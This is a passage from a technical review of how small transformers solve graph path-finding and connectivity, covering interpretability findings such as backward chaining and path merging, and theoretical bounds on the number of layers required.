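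When the team repeated the causal scrubbing without altering what the last two heads read from the edges' target positions and from the registers, the network kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This is weaker evidence than the first scrubbing result, because the less of the network an experiment alters, the more easily the network keeps its performance, whatever the unaltered parts compute.

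### The order of the edges

Brinkmann and colleagues trained on shuffled lists but analysed the network only on lists in backward order, which run from the edges nearest the leaves to those at the root. In a backward list, 7→8 comes before 6→7, so causal masking keeps the position that holds 7→8 from looking up the edge above it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in other orders the edge positions trace the path upward by themselves, as the target token of one edge attends to the edge above. This stopped when the list was in backward order, but the network still solved the task. Brinkmann and colleagues report from preliminary observations that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with different registers, but their detailed evidence covers only one order in one network.

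### Later tests on trees and star graphs

Maltoni and Ferrara reran the experiment with the same architecture and found three things to change. The released code counted correct tokens, although the original paper describes its accuracy as the share of complete paths. The separate tokens for sources and targets were unnecessary. The program that generated the trees added the vertices off the main path in numerical order, so a child there always had a higher number than its parent. After these changes, the network still solved 99.9% of trees, and they report the same backward climb. They observed the network without intervening in it, so they confirmed the accuracy more firmly than the causal claims. They too could not explain how the chains merge.

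Early in training, the network in their rerun predicts the vertices close to the goal much better than those near the root, and it solves short paths before long ones. Training on whole paths therefore gives the network easy cases from the start, which it can extend one step at a time.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the easy cases by using star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave one source. The two-branch graph is a star graph with two branches of eight edges. Their network had eight layers with one head each and had to output only the first vertex on the correct branch. Each training run used a single branch length. The network learned the task for most numbers of branches at length three but failed at length four, although eight layers allow seven backward steps.

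When the model succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path between the goal and the source. When it failed, its attention spread evenly over all the branches. With two branches, its attention was even whether it succeeded or failed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a different method, in which the model follows one branch and chooses the other if the first doesn't lead to the goal. Without a causal test, these attention patterns suggest the same kind of circuit but don't establish it.

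Larger models make errors consistent with tracing back from the goal and stopping too early. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on one branch length and tested them on longer branches, many wrong answers were on the right branch but too far along it. This was true of 95% of errors for Qwen 2.5-7B, which has seven billion weights. On the two-branch graph, an error of this kind would be answering 4, the node reached by five backward steps from the goal, instead of 2. Nobody has looked inside these models to see whether they trace paths backward in this way.

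### Vertices with several parents

Backward chaining needs a graph in which each vertex has at most one incoming edge. Adding the edge 12→5 to the two-branch graph gives vertex 5 two parents, both of which lead back to the root, so one chain per position is no longer enough for a search that goes back from 9.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a network with six layers and four heads per layer on strongly connected graphs, in which every vertex can reach every other. Some heads in its first three layers again appeared to step back from the goal, but edge positions attended to edges both before and after them, as if chains were growing in both directions. The evidence for how this network works is limited to attention patterns. In a general graph, a position has to track a set of vertices instead of a single chain, and Saparov and colleagues found that transformers can learn to merge such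 sets.

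## Merging sets of reachable points in parallel

A network can handle vertices with several parents, like vertex 5 in the two-branch graph with the added edge 12→5, if it stores sets of vertices. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (December 2024; ICLR 2025) describes a network that keeps one such set for every vertex. In each layer, every vertex simultaneously merges its set with that of a vertex on the set's boundary, so the distance the sets cover can double each time. Saparov and colleagues call this path merging. It is Fischer and Meyer's repeated doubling, with one round per layer.

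### The network and its task

The network follows GPT-2's design but has no causal mask. It has six layers with one attention head each. An input has up to 128 tokens. Each edge is written as a marker and two vertices, and after the edges come a marker, the start, the goal, another marker and the start again. In the paper's example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, and the correct output for start 8 and goal 6 is 3.

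The two-branch graph takes 53 tokens in this format. The input has room for 41 edges, so the largest possible lookahead is 20, which needs two branches of 20 edges each. When several paths lead to the goal, the training label comes from one picked at random. In tests, any vertex on a path to the goal counts as correct.

This transformer represents each vertex with a fixed one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose place identifies the vertex, whereas most transformers learn their token vectors. A second one-hot vector identifies the position, and the input concatenates the two instead of adding them. This makes the network easier to analyse, because researchers can change a vertex number or blank out a position without disturbing anything else. The paper gives a hidden dimension of 16, but that can't be the full length of the input vectors, because one-hot codes for 128 positions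 alone take up 128 numbers.

After training on 883 million graphs from a distribution designed to make shortcuts useless, the network chose a correct next vertex in at least 96% of unseen cases at every lookahead from 1 to 20. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) cites this work as empirical support for a theorem that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the path length, because the networks had fewer layers than the paths had vertices. Accuracy alone doesn't establish that, since the tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues also solved paths longer than its six layers, by joining chains that each advanced one edge per layer. Determining which method a network uses requires examining its internals.

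### Merging on the two-branch graph

Each vertex can collect either the vertices it can reach or its ancestors, the vertices that can reach it. The main network of Saparov and colleagues seems to collect ancestors, so the table follows the ancestors of the goal, 9, in the original two-branch graph. Each vertex's set starts with only that vertex.

| Layer | Vertex 9 copies from | That vertex's set | Vertex 9's new set | Edges covered |
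|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8–9 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7–8 | 7–9 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5–7 | 5–9 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1–5 | 1–9 | 8 |

The fourth step works only because vertex 5 has been building its own set in the meantime. Vertex 17 does the same on the lower branch and ends up with 1 and 10–17. After four layers, the goal's set therefore includes 2 but not 10. The last position has two layers left to combine this with the fact that 2 and 10 are the start's two children. A chain that climbs one edge per layer, after using the first layer for preparation, would have covered three edges after four layers.

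An attention head can search for a vertex to copy from in two ways. In what Saparov and colleagues call token matching, it looks for vertex numbers that both sets contain. In the position-based version, it looks for a vertex one step away from a member of the set.

The edge 12→5 no longer causes a problem, because vertex 5 can divide its attention between 4 and 12 in the first layer and store both. After layer 4, the set of vertex 9 correctly includes 2 and 10, since both now lead to the goal.

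### Extracting the computation

To find out whether trained networks work like this, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs a network's computation for one input at a time. They call the copying of information from one position to another in one layer an attention operation. The method determines which attention operations affect the answer and what each depends on.

They first run the network normally and record its internal vectors, attention weights and output scores. Then, in the last layer at the final position, where the network predicts the answer, they set each attention weight to zero and recompute the score of the original answer. If the score drops by more than a threshold α = 0.4, they mark the operation as important. They also test raising the weight to the largest value in its row and rescaling the row. This second test is necessary because at some layers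 a position attends strongly to every token except one, and the missing attention to that token carries the information. If neither test finds an important operation, they keep the ones that lower the score most.

The third step applies the same two changes to every weight in the earlier layers. An operation counts as important if it lowers the answer's score by more than α, or if it changes the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than √d/κ₁, where d is the model dimension and κ₁ is 20. With d = 16, the threshold is 0.2, so the last-layer weight has to change by a factor of about 1.2. If d is instead the length of the full input vector, which is at least 128, the factor has to be about 1.8 or more.

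The fourth step identifies which features of the input each important operation depends on. The researchers replace one vertex number in the input with an unused one, or blank out one position code, and recompute the receiving position's query while leaving the other position's key unchanged. Then they recompute the key while leaving the query unchanged. If the match between query and key changes by more than √d/κ₂, with κ₂ = 10, in the direction that would weaken the operation, the operation depends on that feature. For example, suppose position 9 in the two-branch graph copies from vertex 7 in layer 3. If replacing the number 7 in the input disrupts the query at position 9, that position must already have held information about 7, and the head used it. The researchers freeze the attention weights of all earlier layers during this test so that the change reflects only the current layer.

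The last step starts at the input, where each position contains its own token and position code. An operation is explainable if both positions involved already contain all the features it depends on. The receiving position then contains the union of those features. The researchers apply this rule layer by layer, then delete every operation that has no explainable route to the output. The remaining operations form a tree that leads from the input to the answer.

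This takes L·n²·m·F forward passes, where L is the number of layers, n the input length, m the number of inputs and F the number of altered features. For this network, L·n² is 6 × 128² = 98,304, so the 2,000 inputs in the main test require nearly 200 million passes for each altered feature. The method is impractical for large language models, which have many more layers and much longer inputs.

### How often merging appears

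Saparov and colleagues ran this analysis on 100 graphs from a simple random distribution and on 100 graphs at each lookahead from 1 to 19. They kept only path merges and operations that copied from a vertex reachable from the start or the goal. They counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of path merges carried information from that vertex's token in the first layer to the last position in the last layer.

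The table compares the share of inputs explained with the share of correct answers, which the team measured separately on the same kinds of graph.

| Network | Lookahead | Correct answers | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on lookaheads up to 20 | 1–19 | 96–100% | 92–99% |
| Trained on lookaheads up to 12 | 1 | 100% | 76% |
| Trained on lookaheads up to 12 | 19 | 50% | 84% |
| Trained on simple random graphs | 4 | 93% | 97% |
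| Trained on simple random graphs | 5 | 26% | 88% |

In an untrained network, used as a control, the method found path merging in 5% of inputs at lookahead 1 and in none at higher lookaheads, so the chains don't appear by chance.

In a separate analysis in the paper's appendix, the team measured the size of the steps by counting merges between vertices on the path to the goal in 100 graphs with lookahead 9. In the network trained on all lookaheads, each vertex mostly copied from the vertex one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before it in layer 3 and four steps before it in layer 4. These steps match the table for vertex 9 and are the most direct evidence that the sets grow by doubling.

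The pattern was less consistent in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12. Most merges in layers 1 and 4 ran backward, towards the start, but most in layers 2 and 3 ran forward. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the network's random starting weights. However, they examined only one network of each kind, and the two were trained on different lookaheads, so the training data could equally be responsible.

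### Merges smaller than they could be

A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In the fully trained network, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, with the highest share at lookahead 19.

In the two-branch graph this could happen in layer 3. Vertex 7 occurs twice in the edge list, in 6→7 and in 7→8. Suppose one of these positions already holds the set 5–7 while the other still holds only 6–7. If vertex 9 copies from the second, its new set is 6–9 and covers three edges instead of four. If every vertex loses a step in this way, and all later merges are maximal, the distances develop as follows:

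| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges covered, all merges maximal | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Edges covered, one short merge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Vertex 2 is seven edges from the goal, so with one short merge it now joins the goal's set only after layer 5. The network then has one layer left to choose between 2 and 10, which is still enough to solve the puzzle.

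Saparov and colleagues argue that training doesn't push the network to do better, because the lookaheads in its data don't match powers of two and it has more layers than it needs. The first reason is convincing, since both rows in the table reach a distance of 20 in the same layer, so a network that wastes a step does no worse on the hardest graphs in its training data. The claim about spare layers is harder to reconcile with the doubling pattern. Five layers of perfect doubling cover 16 edges, so a search of 20 steps in one direction needs all six layers. The network would have a layer to spare only if it also used another method, such as joining a set that grows forward from the start with one that grows backward from the goal.

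They also use the short merges to explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 fails on longer ones. It answered 96% of cases correctly at lookahead 14 but only 67% at 16, and no better than about 50% from 17 on. A network that learns just enough merging for 12 steps would behave like this. But the share of merges that were maximal doesn't clearly distinguish this network from the successful one. At lookahead 19, the share was 78% in the failing network and 86% in the successful one, but at lookahead 5 it was higher in the network trained only up to 12. Nobody has lengthened the short merges in this network to test whether it can then handle lookahead 17.

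### What "explained" covers

The extraction step does not assume any algorithm, which Saparov and colleagues present as an advantage over methods that look for a known circuit. The classification step that follows does assume one, because it looks for path merges and drops every operation that doesn't fit. The 92–99% is therefore the share of inputs on which a complete chain of merges exists, not the share of the network's computation that merging accounts for.

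The criterion also does not depend on whether the answer is right, which explains some surprising results. At lookahead 5, the network trained on simple random graphs gave a wrong answer in 74% of cases, yet the method explained 88% of inputs by path merging. If the two samples are alike, the network answered wrongly on at least 62% of inputs that the method explained. A chain of merges that brings every vertex on the right path to the last position may also bring the vertices of the wrong branch. In the two-branch graph, a network whose last position received both 2–9 and 10–17 could meet the criterion and still have to guess between 2 and 10.

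This weakens the claim that the method is highly specific. The method rarely finds merging in an untrained network, but that is an easy test, since the network's attention has no learned structure that could be mistaken for an algorithm. In a trained network that fails, which is a harder test, the method finds merging in most inputs up to lookahead 8. These detections may be correct, since the network may have learned to merge sets without learning to use them over long distances. The share of maximal merges separates the networks better. At lookahead 5, it is 23% for the failing network and 73% for the one that succeeds.

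The opposite mismatch appears at lookahead 1, where the goal is next to the start. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 solved every case, but the method explained only 76% of them. A network needs no merging on such graphs, because it can look up whether an edge leads from the start to the goal. It may have used a similar rule on the other 24%. Or its merges there may have been too weak to cross the thresholds, which would give the same result.

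The method also changes only one attention weight at a time, so it misses information that a network holds in two places, because removing either copy alone changes little. It does not test whether the merges are sufficient to produce the answer. A test like the causal scrubbing of Brinkmann and colleagues would scramble all the discarded operations at once and check whether the network still chose the right vertex. Without such a test, the analysis cannot rule out that another rule also contributes to the answer. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples.

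Despite these objections, the finding still holds for the network with the broadest training. Its merges form a complete chain on almost every input, its copying distances grow as expected from doubling, and it answers almost every question correctly. A simple shortcut would not need to produce the first two results, and it would fail on graphs built to defeat it. The evidence is therefore good that merging is the network's main method, but weaker that it is the only one.

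### Merging elsewhere

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) later found something similar using another method. On several graph tasks, transformers with a causal mask progressively merged tokens, with several merges in the early layers. On path questions they merged edges, and in denser graphs the merging shifted to higher layers. The networks could also recall a vertex's likely neighbours from memorised graph structure, and in wider networks this recall was concentrated in the lower layers. These results make it more plausible that a network trained on graphs can combine merging with other sources of information. They don't confirm the doubling, since merging pairs of edges step by step is compatible with slower growth.

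Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer in which each vertex first gathers its neighbours, and every further layer then doubles the radius that the vertex's vector represents. This proves that the architecture allows doubling, but they set the weights by hand, so the proof doesn't show whether training would find such a solution.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide connectivity in graphs with diameters up to 3ᴸ, which is faster growth than doubling with each layer. The factor of three might come from the way regions merge in an undirected graph. If every vertex stores the vertices within distance r, two of these regions can share a vertex when their centres are 2r apart, and copying the second region extends the first to 3r. In the directed graphs of Saparov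 and colleagues, two vertices can share an ancestor without either leading to the other, as vertices 9 and 17 share the ancestor 1 in the two-branch graph. A vertex that stores only its ancestors can therefore safely copy only from vertices already in its set, which limits it to doubling.

The detailed evidence for path merging comes from networks without a causal mask. Saparov and colleagues also trained masked networks, with learned token vectors and rotary position encoding, but only to test how well they learned larger graphs. A mask blocks information from later edges, so the sets in a masked network would have to grow unevenly, depending on edge order, or merge mainly at the positions after the edge list. Frydenlund notes that the team's success on star graphs was also limited to unmasked networks, since they did not try masked ones on those graphs.

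## How many layers graph connectivity requires

If every merge is maximal, six layers of path merging cover 32 edges, and seven cover 64. Theorists have asked whether any transformer could do better, and whether a fixed number of layers could be enough for graphs of every size. Their theorems are mostly about connectivity, which is whether a path leads from one given vertex to another.

### Why a fixed number of layers probably isn't enough

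The argument relies on TC0, the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the length of the input. Each gate in these circuits outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but only polynomially. Counting votes and multiplying whole numbers are in TC0.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't solve any problem outside TC0. An attention head adds up many values at once, much as a threshold gate does, so a circuit can imitate one transformer layer with a few layers of gates. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the limit still holds if the vectors grow with the input or the model receives blank tokens as extra workspace, as long as the growth is at most polynomial in the input length. The limit also holds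 for a chain of thought whose number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length.

Reachability in directed graphs is probably outside TC0. It belongs to the complexity class NL, and every other problem in NL reduces to it, so a fixed-depth circuit for reachability would yield one for all of them. Most complexity theorists consider this impossible, but nobody has proved it, so the theorems on fixed depth are always conditional.

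Even if the condition holds, it only rules out a network that works for graphs of unlimited size. A six-layer network may still give the right answer on every graph with up to 41 edges, the most that fit in the input of Saparov and colleagues' network. The practical question is how the size of the largest graph a network can handle grows with its depth.

### Two layers for each doubling

Merrill and Sabharwal answer this question by specifying a transformer that solves connectivity with a number of layers that grows as log₂ n, where n is the number of vertices. It uses repeated doubling and keeps two tables of yes-or-no facts. Bₗ(i, j) is true if a path of at most 2ˡ edges leads from i to j. Cₗ(i, k, j) is true if such a path exists through the midpoint k, with at most half of those edges on either side. The network computes the tables in turn:

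B₀(i, j) = there is an edge i→j, or i = j

Cₗ₊₁(i, k, j) = Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j)

Bₗ₊₁(i, j) = Cₗ₊₁(i, k, j) is true for at least one k

Each fact has its own token position. The input starts with the n² entries of the adjacency matrix, whose positions hold the B table. Next come n³ blank padding tokens, whose positions hold the C table. The start s and the goal t follow, written as s copies of one symbol and t copies of another. For the two-branch graph, this makes 289 + 4,913 + 1 + 9 = 5,212 tokens, compared with 52 for the edge list.

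The first 17 layers only prepare for the search. Layer 1 gives every position the values of n, s and t. The next 15 layers work out which vertices each position represents by dividing its position number by n. The quotient and remainder identify the vertices. Layer 17 then fills in B₀.

After that, each round of doubling takes two layers. In the first, the padding position for (i, k, j) attends to the matrix positions for (i, k) and (k, j) and stores whether both entries are true. In the second, the matrix position for (i, j) spreads its attention evenly over the padding positions (i, k, j) for every k. If any of them stores true, the average is above zero, and the matrix position records that j is reachable from i.

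In the two-branch graph, round 3 occupies layers 22 and 23. In layer 22, the position for (1, 5, 9) combines the path from 1 to 5 with the path from 5 to 9, and in layer 23 the position for (1, 9) records that 9 is reachable from 1. Three rounds are enough for this graph, but the number of rounds can't depend on the graph, so the network runs ⌈log₂ 17⌉ = 5 of them. In layer 28, the last token looks up the entry for (1, 9) and outputs the answer.

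The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Setting this to at most d and rounding the logarithm up to be safe gives the corollary that d layers are enough for every graph with up to

n = 2^((d − 20)/2)

vertices. With d = 40 this is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 vertices, and with d = 60 it is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Without the extra rounding, the limit is twice as high:

| Layers | Vertices by the corollary | Vertices by the exact count | Padding tokens for the corollary's graph |
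|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 | 262,144 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 2,048 | about 1.1 billion |
| 60 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | about 10¹⁸ |
| 80 | about 1.1 billion | about 2.1 billion | about 10²⁷ |

Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that with 80 layers, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, graph size is practically unbounded. This is true of depth alone, but the last column shows that the input would become impossibly long well before depth became the limit, because the construction checks n³ combinations in parallel and needs a position for each one.

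The construction also differs from a GPT-style model in its masking. Some heads must be able to look ahead, because the matrix positions read from padding positions that come after them. Preparation and readout alone take 18 layers, so the construction can't fit in the small trained networks, which have only six layers and have evidently learned a method that needs fewer.

### Telling one cycle from two

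The doubling construction shows that a logarithmic number of layers is enough. To argue that it is also necessary, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, compare transformers with massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of a data centre. In this model, many machines split an input, and each has enough memory for only a small part of it. In each round, every machine can do any computation on its own data and then exchanges messages with the others. An algorithm is measured by the number of rounds it takes, regardless of how much local computation it does.

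A transformer works similarly if one thinks of each token position as a machine that computes locally on its own vector and exchanges messages through attention. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out any R-round procedure with R + 1 layers, if its vectors are long enough compared with the machines' memory. They also prove that the machines can simulate each attention layer in a constant number of rounds. Some machines prepare the queries, keys and values, one machine for each pair of tokens multiplies a query by a key, and others add up the results and deliver them.

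The first direction gives an upper bound on the number of layers. Known parallel algorithms find the connected components of an undirected graph in O(log D) rounds, where D is the largest diameter of any component, so a transformer can do it in O(log D) layers. The vectors' dimension need only grow as a small power of the input length N, and the input can be an ordinary edge list without padding.

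The second direction gives the lower bound, which depends on a conjecture about distinguishing a single cycle of N vertices from two separate cycles of N/2 vertices each. With N = 16, the choice is between one ring of 16 and two rings of 8. Every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, and any seven vertices in a row look the same, so telling the cases apart requires following a ring all the way round or combining information from many machines. According to the conjecture, machines with memory well below N need a number of rounds at least proportional to log N. Computer scientists have looked for faster methods without success and use the conjecture to derive other results, but they have not proved it.

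If the conjecture is true, a transformer with few layers can't decide connectivity, because the machines could simulate the transformer and solve the puzzle faster than the conjecture allows. More precisely, the number of layers must grow at least as fast as log D if D grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of N, and the product of vector length and number of heads grows no faster than D raised to some fixed power below 1.

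The theorem needs the limit on size because the theory lets each position compute any function of its own vector. A position whose vector can hold the entire graph could gather it in one layer and compute the answer there. Small trained networks often have vectors this large. Stan, one of the maze models of Spies and colleagues, has vectors of 512 numbers for a prompt of about 105 tokens. The theorem therefore describes what must eventually happen as graphs get much larger and networks don't get much wider, but it doesn't explain why a particular six-layer network fails on a particular graph.

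Transformers need so few layers because any position can attend to any other. A vertex can therefore receive information from far away in a single step, once the model has computed which position to attend to. Graph neural networks send information only along the edges of the graph, and for related problems they need a number of layers that grows roughly as a power of N unless they are very wide.

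### Which graph questions are harder

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, use the same comparison to sort graph questions into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Layers that suffice | Vector length that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | number of vertices or edges, whether an edge exists, number of neighbours | 1 | proportional to log N |
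| Parallelizable | undirected connectivity, whether the graph has a cycle | proportional to log N | a small power of N, in most cases with extra blank tokens |
| Search | shortest path, diameter, directed reachability | proportional to log N | slightly more than √N |

The lower bounds for the first two rows differ in strength. Sanford and colleagues prove without any conjecture that a single layer can't decide connectivity, detect cycles or find shortest paths unless the vector length times the number of heads grows almost in proportion to N. The bound showing that parallelizable tasks need logarithmic depth again depends on the conjecture about cycles, but it holds even if the network has a polynomial number of blank tokens.

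The two-branch graph belongs to the search class because its edges have directions, which restrict how regions can merge. If a transformer of a certain depth can solve one task in the search class, transformers of about that depth can solve the rest.

In 2024 it was an open question whether blank tokens could replace the long vectors for search tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction seems to show that they can for directed reachability, since it needs only logarithmic depth, short vectors and n³ blank tokens. Its input is an adjacency matrix instead of an edge list, but a network with enough blank tokens should be able to convert an edge list into a matrix.

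### An exact limit for a simplified transformer

These results either leave constants open or, like the 18 extra layers, include constants that depend on the construction. Ye and colleagues found an exact number for a simpler network in a 2025 paper, revised in February 2026. The network receives an undirected graph as an adjacency matrix A with ones along the diagonal. The diagonal lets a walk stay where it is, so entry (i, j) of the matrix power Aᵏ is positive exactly when j is at most k steps from i.

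The simplification is that each layer appends its result to the vectors instead of adding it in. The vectors double in length with each layer, but nothing overwrites anything else. Each vertex starts with its own identity and its row of A, and layer ℓ computes

hₗ = [ hₗ₋₁ , (1/n) · ReLU( hₗ₋₁ Wₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ ) · hₗ₋₁ ]

where hₗ holds the vectors of all vertices, Wₗ contains the layer's weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. At the end, the network adds up the pieces of each vector. A positive number in row i and column j means that i and j are connected.

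Suppose Wₗ is the identity matrix, which multiplies without changing anything, and hₗ₋₁ contains the matrix Aᵐ. The product inside the ReLU then contains Aᵐ · Aᵐ = A²ᵐ, which is positive for two vertices up to 2m steps apart, whose known regions overlap. The last factor then copies everything that the other vertex knows, another m steps, and the result contains

A²ᵐ · Aᵐ = A³ᵐ

So the distance triples in each layer. It starts at 1, so it is 3 after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. If we ignore the directions in the two-branch graph, it becomes a chain of 17 vertices that runs from 9 through 1 to 17, with a diameter of 16. From one end of this chain, the network's knowledge grows as follows:

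| Layers | Distance covered | Vertices that 9 is known to be connected to |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 6–8 |
| 2 | 9 | 1–8 and 10 |
| 3 | 27 | all |

After layer 1, vertices 9 and 3 both hold information about vertex 6, so layer 2 matches 9 with 3 and passes 3's information to 9. That information also covers vertices 2, 1 and 10. Two layers are therefore enough to connect 9 with 1, which are eight steps apart, but covering the whole chain takes three.

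Ye and colleagues also prove that if none of the network's weights are negative, then for every choice of weights there is a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 on which the network gets at least one pair wrong. The proof has two cases. In the first, the network wrongly links two unconnected vertices on some graph. Without negative numbers, no later layer can cancel this mistake, so it reaches the output. One can then keep the few vertices responsible for it and arrange the others in a chain of 3ᴸ + 1 edges, which gives a graph of the required diameter on which the network is still wrong. In the second case, the network never links unconnected vertices. It can then pass information only between regions that overlap, so the distance over which each vertex has information at most triples with each layer, and the network misses the connection between two vertices that are 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart.

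The proof requires graphs with at least (7/3) · 3ᴸ + 2 vertices so that there are enough for the chain in the first case. The minimum is 9 vertices for one layer, 23 for two and 65 for three.

The team then tested the limit by training a two-layer version on random graphs with 24 vertices and a three-layer version on random graphs with 64, and measuring how often each recognised a connected pair at each distance. Accuracy was at least 99% for pairs up to 9 steps apart with two layers and up to 27 with three, and neither network was reliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer, which adds each layer's output to the residual stream, was also reliable only up to 9 steps. The theorem did not guarantee these results, because the team had not forced any of the weights to be non-negative. Negative weights might in principle allow a network to reach further, but none of the trained networks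 did.

The bound depends on the graph's diameter rather than its number of vertices. A thousand vertices that are all within nine steps of each other need only two layers, while a chain of 30 vertices needs four. However, the input has to give each vertex its complete list of neighbours, so each vertex's vector must have room for one number per vertex in the graph. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids long vectors by using more positions.

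### Running the same layers again

A normal transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the size of the graphs it can handle. If it could run some of its layers repeatedly, it could handle larger graphs with the same weights by repeating those layers more times. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works this way. After 17 preparatory layers, it repeats the same two layers, which update C and B, ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applies one final layer.

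Layers only add to the residual stream, so when a layer is reused, its new results would mix with its earlier ones, a problem that ordinary networks don't have. The construction therefore has to erase old values by adding their negatives before it writes new ones. Most transformers normalise the stream when reading from it, which makes this harder because the layer reads a rescaled value instead of the number it stored.

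In *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (2024), Back de Luca and Fountoulakis set the weights of a looped transformer by hand so that it imitates textbook graph algorithms one step at a time. Its working memory is a table with one row per vertex, which records details such as whether the search has visited that vertex, and an extra row for general information such as the current vertex. Some heads multiply their attention weights by the adjacency matrix, so they can fetch the current vertex's neighbours directly. Because the graph is never stored in the table, the size of the weights doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

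In this design, breadth-first search takes 17 layers, as does Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths when edges have different lengths. Depth-first search takes 15, and a method for finding all groups of vertices that can reach one another takes 22. After each pass through these layers, the network checks a flag showing whether the algorithm has finished, and runs again if it hasn't.

Breadth-first and depth-first search are nearly the same program here. Whenever the search discovers new vertices, it gives them a priority number, and it always continues from the vertex with the lowest number. In breadth-first search, the numbers increase over time, so the search continues from the oldest discovery and visits vertices in order of their distance from the start. In depth-first search, the numbers decrease, so the search continues from the newest discovery and follows one branch.

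Such a loop is much slower than doubling. Finding the lowest number takes a number of passes proportional to n, and the network must repeat this each time it moves to another vertex, so the total number of passes grows roughly as n². On the two-branch graph, that would be hundreds of passes of 17 layers each, compared with 28 layers in all for the doubling construction.

A loop doesn't remove every limit on graph size either. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis identify vertices by points on a circle, and a computer can only tell apart points separated by some minimum angle. The priority numbers also grow with the graph until they exceed the largest value the network's if-then operation can handle. Beyond these limits, the network may give a wrong answer or run forever because it never sets the flag.

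### What weights can express and what training finds

Researchers chose the weights in all of these constructions by hand. Training instead starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each of which has to reduce the errors on the training examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis explain that this process is unlikely to find their solution because their algorithms depend on sharp decisions, such as whether one number is smaller than another, which the network has to imitate with steep but continuous functions. The more exact the imitation, the narrower the range of weights around the solution with low error, and the harder the solution is to find.

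The solutions based on doubling look easier to learn. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky trained causally masked networks on a task in which each token points to the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. The answer is the token reached by following k pointers, starting from the last token. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last a points to the b after the previous a, and that b points to the c after the previous b, so the answer for k = 2 is c.

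This amounts to following a chain of k edges. Their construction does it with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, and the trained networks needed the same number. Four layers were enough for k up to 4, five for k up to 8 and six for k up to 16. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate jumps in the construction. This is evidence that a network with a causal mask can learn to double the length of its jumps, which the experiments on path merging left open. However, the task is easier than searching a graph, because there is only one edge to follow from each node and every jump goes to an earlier position, so the mask never hides information the network needs.

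Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar pattern on a task without graphs, in which the network tracks a series of rearrangements of five objects. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers and measured the longest series each handled with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in their most efficient construction. With depth fixed at six layers, doubling the vector length let the network track only about seven more rearrangements, though this estimate comes from just four vector lengths. They ran no training experiments on graphs, so these results support their general theory about depth more than the specific figure of 2^((d − 20)/2) vertices.

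A task that is easy in theory can still be hard to learn. Counting a vertex's neighbours takes a single layer in theory, whereas connectivity takes a number of layers that grows with the graph. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues trained transformers with 60 million weights on both tasks using GraphQA, a benchmark of questions about small graphs. After 1,000 training examples, the network answered 92.9% of connectivity questions correctly but only 31.5% of neighbour-counting questions. After 100,000 examples, the scores were 98.0% and 91.7%. Part of the gap between the tasks is probably due to the test, since one type of graph neural network scored 83.8% on connectivity with either amount of training, which suggests that a network can reach that score by always giving the same answer.

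A score like this can also hide how a network solves the task. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer, which has a capacity of 9, and it was almost perfect on new random graphs of the kind it had trained on. They also tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices. The longest distance in these graphs is 9, so a two-layer transformer with the right weights could solve them, but the trained network got almost none of them completely right. Training deeper networks didn't help, and the team traced the failure to the choice of training graphs.

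## Paths found by distance between learned vectors

The theorems on depth concern networks that extend known paths from layer to layer. A network could avoid most of that work by giving each part of the graph a vector, placing neighbouring parts close together, and comparing a few distances to choose its next step. Researchers have found some networks that compute such vectors for each new graph in the prompt and others that store them in their weights for one fixed graph.

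### Shortest paths with two layers

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style networks to write out shortest paths. The graphs are undirected and connected, have 3 to 10 vertices and may contain loops. The prompt lists the edges, each followed by a marker, then the vertices, the start and the goal. They trained on about a million examples and tested on half a million from unseen graphs, shuffling the edges and renumbering the vertices each time.

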